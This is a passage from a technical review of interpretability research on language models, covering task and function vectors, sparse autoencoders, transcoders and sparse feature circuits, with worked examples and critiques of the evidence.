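Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens, using three pairs that transferred well. Replacing up to seven tokens had almost no effect, replacing ten gave 10% transfer, and replacing all of them gave 90%. They conclude that every output position contributes necessary information. A simpler reading is that the original examples were still interfering with the new ones. With ten tokens replaced, almost half the output tokens still showed the original task, so the threshold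 may reflect how many original tokens remain rather than how many tokens the task needs.

### The output-format explanation

Cheng and Zhang propose that the examples encode a template for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", and that a task transfers only into prompts with a compatible template. Capitalising did not transfer to a version of the task with a full stop after the answer. Writing a word's length as "5" did not transfer to writing it as "five". But "word word" transferred to "word, word" 90% of the time. Templates can be fairly abstract, since classifying sentiment as "positive" or "negative" transferred to and from classifying it as "good" or "bad" in 95–100% of trials.

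Format evidently matters, but some of the evidence for templates is weak. In one test, activations for repeating a word twice transferred perfectly to a task that repeats a word a stated number of times, but only when that number was two. Both tasks then appear to have the same correct answer, so the model could score 100% even if the intervention did nothing. One of the seven successful pairs is also hard to interpret because it moves capitalisation into prompts for doubling numbers, and capitalising "5" leaves it unchanged.

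Format also fails to predict many of the results. Capitalising a word and giving its length transferred in both directions at 80–100%, although one task produces a word and the other a digit. Giving an opposite and capitalising both produce a single word, but neither transferred to the other. Cheng and Zhang summarise the results by saying that procedural tasks with matching numbers of output tokens transfer and semantic tasks do not, which describes the pattern without explaining it.

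### Why one token is sometimes enough

The experiments differ in the prompt that receives the activation and in the token that the researchers replace.

| Study | Examples in the receiving prompt | What the researchers replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | None | Final arrow | 80–90% of few-shot accuracy |
| Hendel and colleagues | Another task | Final arrow | 77–95% accuracy on the injected task |
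| Cheng and Zhang | Another task | One token in the final example or the query | 0% |
| Cheng and Zhang | Another task | All example tokens | 96% for the best pair |

The examples in the prompt explain part of the conflict. Cheng and Zhang's prompts always contained examples of a different task, whereas a prompt without examples has nothing to counteract an injected vector. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the task vectors that Hendel and colleagues injected usually determined which task the model performed even when the prompt contained examples of another task.

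The more important difference is probably the position. Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token before the answer. Cheng and Zhang tested the last example token, a separator and the first token of the query, but not the final token. Replacing the activation at one example's output leaves four other examples that still show the original task, and the final token can receive that information through attention. Replacing the final token's activation after it has collected this information overwrites all of it. Repeating Cheng and Zhang's experiment at the final token would test this explanation.

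Dong and colleagues measured which attention connections most affected the answer in a full-sized language model. In layer 10, each example's output token drew mainly on that example's own input and output. In layer 12, the final arrow in the prompt drew on the output tokens of all the examples. Injecting a task vector worked best at the next layer, layer 13.

In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a similar sequence in LLaMA-7B. They gave the model examples with random answers, which contain no competing rule, and replaced the activations at all the answer tokens with those from a normal prompt. For country capitals, this worked best at earlier layers than injecting a single task vector at the final token did. The task information therefore seems to start at the separate answers and then converge on the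 final token.

The task representation may not always converge on one token. Zheng and colleagues also used a task in which the model outputs 1 for strings of at least six characters and 0 for shorter ones, a boundary that a single example cannot define. Accuracy was 78% with real examples, 57% with a task vector, 61% with a task vector averaged over many prompts, and 66% with all the answer tokens replaced. Guessing would give 50%. The advantage of replacing all the answer tokens was modest, and on a similar task with digits the averaged task vector did slightly better (62% against 60%). Still, the results suggest that a rule that depends on several examples is harder to compress into one token, as the counting tasks in Gemma 3 also were.

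### Sufficient and necessary positions

Hendel and colleagues found that injecting a vector at the final token can be enough to make the model perform a task, even when the examples in the prompt demonstrate a different one. This does not establish that the final token is necessary when nothing is injected.

Cheng and Zhang's 0% result shows that replacing one example token cannot override the rest of the prompt. The token could still contribute, with its effect outweighed by the other tokens.

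Cheng and Zhang tested necessity by adding random noise at the last token of the final example. Accuracy did not fall, whichever layer received the noise, so the model does not need that token, as expected when four other examples remain. Zheng and colleagues found that resetting answer tokens in normal prompts lowered accuracy gradually, as we would expect if several examples contribute to the answer.

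Noise at the first token of the query reduced accuracy by 53–100% in layers 0 to 14, and Cheng and Zhang conclude that this position is necessary. But this is poor evidence that the query token holds the task, because the token also holds at least part of the word that the model has to transform. Noise that removes the information about "cat" would stop the model from capitalising it, even if the model's representation of the task were intact.

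### Spread over layers in small transformers

All these interventions replace activations in one layer at a time. If a model builds up the task gradually over several layers, no single layer may contain a complete version to transfer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, examined this possibility in small transformers that they trained from scratch. In their main task, each prompt contains pairs (x, y) with

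y = wᵀx

where w is a hidden vector of six numbers that changes from prompt to prompt. The task is w, and the model must infer it from up to 63 examples.

In a three-layer model where each output token y directly followed its input x, the researchers found a task vector at the y tokens, usually in the second layer. Injecting this vector into a prompt without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. When an extra token separated x from y, standing for the arrow in "hot → cold", the researchers found no usable task vector. They suggest that language models summarise the task at the arrow because they have learned its meaning from ordinary text.

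Deeper models learned the regression task but had less distinct task vectors. In models with five or six layers, injection did little better than chance, and no layer worked consistently. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the task information may be distributed over several layers, or that a more capable model may compute the answer directly from the examples without storing w anywhere. Failure at every single layer is compatible with both explanations, but injecting activations at several layers together would help distinguish them.

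Depth alone does not prevent a task vector from forming. When the researchers changed the task to y = sin(wᵀx), a six-layer model usually formed one in its third layer. Wider models had weaker task vectors for regression, but clearer ones for a task with the rule y = (ax + b) mod 1000, where a and b vary. The researchers suspect that the regression tasks allow a shortcut that the modular task does not.

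Restricting attention had the opposite effect to adding layers. When each token could attend only to a window of three to seven tokens, a five-layer model kept a stable task vector throughout the prompt, though its predictions became slightly worse. This makes sense if a model stores a summary of the examples mainly when it cannot attend directly to them.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also changed the training to concentrate the task in a chosen layer. The usual loss penalises errors in predicting y from the examples. They added a second penalty for errors when the model sees only a new query and the vector copied from that layer:

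total loss = error with examples + error with only the vector

In eight-layer models, ordinary training produced task vectors that were almost useless. With the added loss, the vectors worked nearly as well as the examples if the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the network. Accuracy with examples stayed about the same, and the models performed better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the rule changed partway through.

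The same kind of network can therefore solve a task with or without a strong local representation of it, and accuracy alone does not show whether it has one. Other small models have formed such a representation without a special training loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied transformers trained on sequences whose transition probabilities define the task, and traced the task vector to the output of a single attention layer. The rest of the network appeared to identify the task from that output alone, so in this case the task vector was also an identifiable component of a circuit.

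## Breaking activations into sparse features

Function vectors and task vectors each give one direction for a task that researchers choose in advance. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a task. It learns a large dictionary of directions for reconstructing a model's activations on ordinary text, and they work out afterwards what each direction represents.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

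The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here E is a matrix with one row per feature, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b and c are constant vectors. The number of features, m, is usually many times the number of dimensions. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In the simplest version, ReLU, it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimises

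loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes the SAE to use few features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both used this design. They kept every direction at length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

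Take a two-dimensional activation x = (1.6, 1.3) and a dictionary of three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, −1). If the rows of E are the same three vectors and the constants are zero, the encoder computes

d₁·x = 1.6, d₂·x = 2.0, d₃·x = −1.3

ReLU removes the third value. The decoder then gives 1.6d₁ + 2.0d₂ = (2.8, 1.6), which overshoots because d₁ and d₂ overlap and each responds to part of the other. Adding a constant of −1.6 in the encoder would reduce d₁'s activation to zero, but it would also reduce d₂'s from 2.0 to 0.4, making the reconstruction far too small. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the weakness of ReLU, since the adjustment that removes false positives also shrinks true positives.

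Two other functions avoid the problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, only d₂ remains, at its full strength of 2.0. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so any threshold between 1.6 and 2.0 gives the same result here. The jump at the threshold has no useful slope for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the values near the threshold to estimate how the average loss changes with it.

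The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. If only d₂ is active, with strength s, the loss in the example is (2 − s)² + 0.25 + λs. This is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2, below the best-fitting value of 2. TopK needs no penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs use an L0 penalty, which depends only on the number of active features, not their size.

Even then, the features an SAE uses for a given activation depend partly on its settings. The combination 0.625d₁ + 1.625d₂ reconstructs x exactly. If each active feature adds a penalty of λ, this solution has a total loss of 2λ, while the one-feature solution has a loss of 0.25 + λ. Using two features is therefore better only when λ is below 0.25.

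### An answer to components with several uses

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They had first tried to prevent such mixed responses by training models with very sparse activations, but found that neurons can have several meanings even without superposition.

Bricken and colleagues use a simple example to show why training can favour a neuron with two meanings. A model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. They concluded that it was better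 to let the model's neurons mix features and to separate the features afterwards.

The main dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 4,096 features for 512 neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron matched this feature, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction was instead spread over many neurons, with sizeable weights on 27, and each of those neurons can contribute to many other features.

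The same is true of attention heads and layers when the SAE reads the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the encoder's value for feature i is also a sum:

eᵢ·x + bᵢ = eᵢ·(output of component 1) + eᵢ·(output of component 2) + … + bᵢ

where eᵢ is the feature's row in E, and the token's own embedding counts as one of the components. Suppose three heads contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, everything else contributes nothing, and the feature's threshold is 1.0. Together they activate the feature, but none could do so alone, and removing any one of them turns it off. Each head's output also has a dot product with every other row of E, so one head can contribute to many features at once. This is why researchers offered SAEs, which give each use its own direction, as an answer to heads and neurons with several uses.

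Cunningham and colleagues used the task of naming a sentence's indirect object to test whether such directions isolate a behaviour. In Pythia-410M, they replaced the strengths of selected features with their values from a sentence containing a different name. They needed fewer replacements and smaller changes to the activations than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

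### Naming features and testing the names

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues then had the language model use this description to predict the feature's strength on other text, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Scores varied widely among the first five features in one dictionary. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

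A poor description of a unit can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because it covers all those cases, but it also covers many where the unit is inactive. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be unrepresentative. When the Arabic feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% at strengths above 5.

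Descriptions based on input text also don't show how a feature affects the output. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature during processing and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Steering instead adds a feature's direction to test whether the output moves towards the described concept. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) samples 300 features from each SAE, steers those with valid descriptions on three prompts, and has a language model rate the change from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as a success.

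A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so steering experiments need controls. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares features with random directions over a range of positive and negative strengths. Some features steer a model more easily than others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that this can be partly predicted from how closely other directions in the dictionary surround a feature's direction, though the prediction weakens in deep layers.

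### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, so it describes a state of the model rather than a step in its computation. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where T(x) is the transcoder's output. Each feature then has an encoder vector that determines which inputs activate it and a decoder vector that gives its contribution to the output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), the researchers calculated directly from the weights which vocabulary tokens would most activate one feature in GPT-2 small. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect mainly Polish surnames. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, the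 link between two features depends on the input, and a connection found in one sentence may be absent in another.

Dunefsky and colleagues also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing which were which, and found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer gap with automated scoring. A language model used a written description of each feature to predict which passages would activate it. In a small Pythia model, the predictions were right 78.7% of the time for transcoders and 70.2% for SAEs. The disagreement may come partly from the SAEs, which Dunefsky and colleagues trained on the MLP layer's input and Paulo and colleagues on its output. Adding a direct linear path from input to output raised the transcoder's score to 80.9% and made it a more accurate substitute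 for the layer.

### Features for concepts and features for functions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for two kinds of feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. Value-like features represent properties of the text, such as Arabic script or Polish surnames. Pointer-like features represent operations whose result changes with the prompt, such as "copy the word that came next last time". The names come from programming, where a program can store either a value or the location of one.

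The test for concepts is whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others. It transfers feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. An automatic search was meant to find a small set of features sufficient for this change, but it selected 2,828 to 12,900, depending on the SAE.

The search for function features used four tasks with examples in the prompt: copying from a repeated sequence of random words, finding the label that goes with certain trigger words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words. Features qualified if they were active at the last token in at least 90% of the examples and consistently across different sets of demonstrations. Only 4 to 78 features per task qualified, and none was among the concept features of the same SAE.

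The researchers then removed each task's features together and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of features of similar frequency and strength. The results below are for the TopK SAE, on queries that the intact model always answered correctly.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
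| Trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Some features served several tasks. The sets for copying and trigger words shared 40% of their combined features, which suggests that part of the mechanism is general. A task can depend heavily on a handful of features at this layer and token, but this result does not show how many heads wrote them.

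The second part of the study removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in all the logits. If a feature always has the same effect, these changes point in one direction. Among 239 function features (counting a feature once for each task that selected it), only three had a single consistent direction and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the study's categories. Concept features showed more structure, with 14% to 36% having some low-dimensional pattern in their effects, depending on the SAE and excluding features with too few usable contexts. But only 25 of about 10,600 had a single consistent direction, so consistent directions were no more common for concepts than for functions.

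Part of the contrast may come from how the features were selected. The function features had to be active in nearly every prompt of a task, whatever the answer, while the concept features had to help change a city's country. The rule for function features favours those with varied effects on the output.

Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may be inadequate for controlling operations such as copying, but function vectors are a reason for caution about this conclusion. The function vector for capitals is one fixed direction in the residual stream, yet its effects on the logits would also look scattered because they depend on the country in the query. A task representation can therefore have a stable direction where the model stores it without having one in the output. The study does rule out reading nearly all the task features it examined as fixed preferences for certain words.

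### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter a lot. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the original activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

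Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. In their fitted curves, the error also levels off above zero. Experimenters can add the error back after changing a feature. Hoang and colleagues did this when they removed features together, so the damage they measured came from removing the features and not from a poor reconstruction. The error may still contain part of the mechanism, which a list of active features will omit.

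Dictionary size also affects what counts as one feature. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. Even in the main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, several features together represented Arabic script. The main Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-" (the definite article), but another Arabic feature did.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE with one feature for words starting with L and another for the token "lion", where the first may fail to activate on "lion". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation is g + s, where g represents "starts with L", s represents whatever else is specific to "lion", and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and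 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. One feature along (g + s)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, for an L1 penalty of about 1.41. An L0 penalty is also lower with the single feature.

An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented the concept. Paulo and colleagues report that transcoders showed absorption about as often as SAEs did. They suggest that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, may help.

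### Dictionaries that change and features that curve

If features are real units of the model, training a second SAE should find them again. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature in the first model. However, they had chosen their examples to be easy to analyse, so other features may be less stable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

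Results also depend on the type of SAE. In Hoang and colleagues' copying task, using the same language model and layer, removing five features from the ReLU dictionary left accuracy at 95.7%, while removing four from the Matryoshka dictionary reduced it to 64.3%. A claim about how many features a task uses is therefore incomplete without naming the dictionary, much as a claim about a circuit is incomplete without naming the ablation method.

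Another objection is that a feature may not be a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A two-dimensional representation could still be made of separate features that vary independently, as latitude and longitude may, or that are never active together, as breeds of dog may be. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the space separates it in either way. The days of the week scored among the clearest irreducible features in GPT-2 small.

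The circular shape is useful for arithmetic because moving two days forward is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. No fixed shift in a straight line would take every day to the right one. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use these circles to add days and months.

SAEs can still partly capture the circle. A dictionary tends to cover it with many similar directions, and Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. The circle also lies in a flat subspace, so the activation can still be a sum of features. But the calculation depends on the group as a whole, which a researcher could miss by inspecting or steering its members one by one.

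### Comparison with random dictionaries

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features were easier to describe than random directions, though only slightly in the last layer. Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test in which they fixed only part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest.

They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. Gao and colleagues similarly note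 that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but would explain nothing.

The researchers compared a trained SAE with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. The first kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder weights random. The third let the directions move only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. In the table, "concept detection" means classifying text from one feature, where guessing scores 0.50, and "editing" is the test that moves Paris to Japan.

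| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Feature descriptions scored 0.88 for the SAE with nearly fixed directions and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

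However, no single restricted version matched the trained SAE on everything. The strictest versions did clearly worse on editing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on concept detection.

The restricted SAE, which did best, can learn a good deal about real features while staying "near" its random start. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u matches a real feature after training, the direction has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the editing score then fell only to 0.68, so this test does not show how much of the performance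 comes from learning.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they did not test transcoders. Steering experiments in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) raise a similar doubt. The paper compares learned features with controls that include eight random dictionaries. The best learned intervention beat the strongest control by 2.44% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the correct label, below the 5% threshold the study had set in advance.

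## Building circuits out of sparse features

A list of active features describes a model's state at one layer and token, but it does not show what activated those features or how they affect the answer. Circuit analysis tries to trace these causes and effects, so several groups have combined the two methods by searching for circuits whose nodes are features instead of attention heads and MLP layers.

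### Features and errors as nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits of this kind in the six-layer model Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each activation then exactly equals a sum of features plus a reconstruction error, which made up 1–15% of the variance. The researchers could therefore rewrite the activations as these sums without changing the model's output, and then alter one term at a time. Each feature at each token position is a node in the circuit, and so is each error. Error nodes have no interpretation, but their effects show how much of a behaviour the features do not account for.

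The main test was grammatical agreement. The model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The teacher", and the reverse after "The teachers". The measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the singular sentence but the node is set to its value from the plural one.

Patching hundreds of thousands of features one by one would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. Ordinary attribution patching uses only the gradient at the clean value, so its estimate can be wrong. Suppose the output being measured is m = max(0, a − 1), where a is a feature's strength, and patching raises a from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. The researchers instead averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.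 In this example the points are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the five points above 1 and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in a gives an estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. In practice, ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but its estimates were too low in the earliest layers.

The circuit consists of the nodes and edges with large estimated effects. Averaged over four types of sentence, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison is biased towards features, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, though removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The tests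 also left the first two layers intact, because features there mostly respond to particular words.

The circuit the researchers interpreted in detail covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". It has 86 nodes and two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect clause boundaries help carry this information to the end of the clause. The account is plausible, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the interpreted circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. The larger circuits are more faithful, but nobody has explained them node by node.

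### Editing a classifier through its features

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions and inspected each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated words, and set those 55 to zero.

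The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. For gender, 50% is ideal because it means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
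| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After further training on the original biased data, the edited classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data. This result is better evidence for the features than the faithfulness scores are, because the edited classifier was tested on people unlike those in the training set. But the researchers had built the gender bias into the data themselves, so the experiment does not show that inspecting features would expose an unknown bias.

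The neuron comparison is also uneven. The researchers gave the neurons an advantage by choosing them with labels from the balanced data, which they did not use to choose the features. But a behaviour involves many more neurons than features, so removing only 55 of each puts the neurons at a disadvantage.

The researchers also grouped contexts automatically and found thousands of circuits without choosing a task. One group contained prompts where the model continues a numbered series, as in "A3 … A" followed by "4". Its circuit combined general features for the next item in a sequence with narrower features that respond to particular repeated patterns. What seems to be one behaviour can therefore involve several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues later found with circuits made of components.

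### Cleaning a task vector

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this framework to function vectors. They wanted to know which features a task vector contains and how the model forms them. Their main model was Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers and about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They used 23 tasks, including opposites, capitals, translation and picking an item from a list, and averaged each task vector over many prompts.

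The obvious method is to pass the task vector through an SAE and read off the active features. This gave more than ten features on average at the best layers, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector worked noticeably worse than the original. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute the irrelevant features partly to averaging. An SAE is trained on activations that each come from one token in one text, whereas a task vector averages many such activations. If a feature for a particular word is strongly active in one prompt out of ten, the average still contains a tenth of it. An existing method that searches for a small set of features to match the vector also failed.

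Task vector cleaning selects features by their effect on the task. It starts from the SAE's own feature strengths, θ, and repeats three steps.

1. Build a vector from the current strengths.
2. Add it at the arrow in 24 prompts without examples, and measure the model's loss on the correct answers.
3. Adjust the strengths to reduce

loss on the answers + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₘ|)

The second term pushes unhelpful features towards zero. Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving, and often improving, the vector's effect on new word pairs.

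The improvement shows that cleaning does more than describe the original vector. It optimises the features to produce correct answers, so it could find a combination that works well but that the model never uses. Starting from the SAE's encoding makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so showing that the model uses these features requires separate evidence.

### Features that detect and features that execute

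In ordinary text, one feature in the cleaned vector for opposites is active on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", just before the second word. Kharlapenko and colleagues call features like this task-execution features. Adding one of them to a prompt without examples usually helped one task or a few related ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature for switching languages, so the model needs another feature to specify which language. The published heatmap makes the features look more specific than they are, because it rescales the effects and sets small ones to zero. But the unfiltered results still show that only a few features strongly help each task.

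The name "execution" may be too strong for some of these features. One of the features for turning verbs into "-ing" forms is generally active before "-ing" words, regardless of the preceding text. It seems to represent the kind of word that comes next, and other parts of the model would have to determine which word.

A search for circuits then found task-detection features, which are active when a text has just completed an instance of the task. For opposites, they would be active on "cold" in "hot → cold". Steering with them worked best at layer 11, one layer earlier than for the execution features. The table shows how the total activation of each kind of feature is divided among the tokens of few-shot prompts.

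| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Example output | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

The researchers searched for execution features at the arrow and tested detection features at the outputs, so part of this division comes from the method. But the method did not force the features to be nearly inactive elsewhere. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a classifier can identify the task at almost any token in a few-shot prompt, and the feature results suggest that the model represents the task through different features at different tokens.

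Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether detection features activate execution features by pairing the strongest of each for every task. They removed the detection feature's direction while holding the attention patterns fixed, and the execution feature became substantially less active for most tasks. This fits the evidence that task information starts at the example outputs and converges on the final arrow. It also shows that the features at the two places differ.

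The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for "-ing" forms. One possible reason is that some tasks have no single detection feature. The researchers found separate features for particular answers, such as one for "journalism", and removing only the strongest would leave the rest. Fixing the attention patterns also hides any effect a detection feature has on where heads attend.

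### How much of the model a feature circuit covers

Circuits of 500 nodes were enough to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6 in Gemma 1 2B. Each node is one feature at one type of token, such as all the arrows in a prompt, so a single node can cover the feature's activity at several tokens. Ablating the top nodes for one task mostly harmed that task and closely related ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 17 and left the ten earlier layers intact. The gradient estimates were poor in the earlier layers, whose features mostly respond to individual words. The score of 0.6 therefore measures how well the circuit replaces less than half of the model.

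When the researchers restricted the ablation to layers 11 and 12, 10–60 nodes were enough for the same score. A task can therefore depend on a few dozen features in two layers and hundreds across eight, so neither count alone measures the size of its representation. Each layer has three dictionaries, so 500 nodes across eight layers average about 21 per dictionary. That is few compared with the thousands of features in a dictionary, but still a lot for a person to interpret.

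The circuit also does not identify attention heads, because each attention SAE reads the combined output of all the heads in a layer. An attention feature could therefore come from one head or several. The study connects task vectors to features, and features to one another, but does not show whether the heads that Todd and colleagues found write the execution features.

Subtracting execution features from full few-shot prompts gave less clear results than adding them to prompts without examples. The damage was much less specific to the task, and features unrelated to the task also had large effects. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw a prompt with many examples activate several competing execution features, which may explain these results.

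### A replacement model for one prompt

An attribution graph describes how a model chooses one token in one prompt, whereas Marks and Kharlapenko average over many prompts for a task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024.

They begin with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

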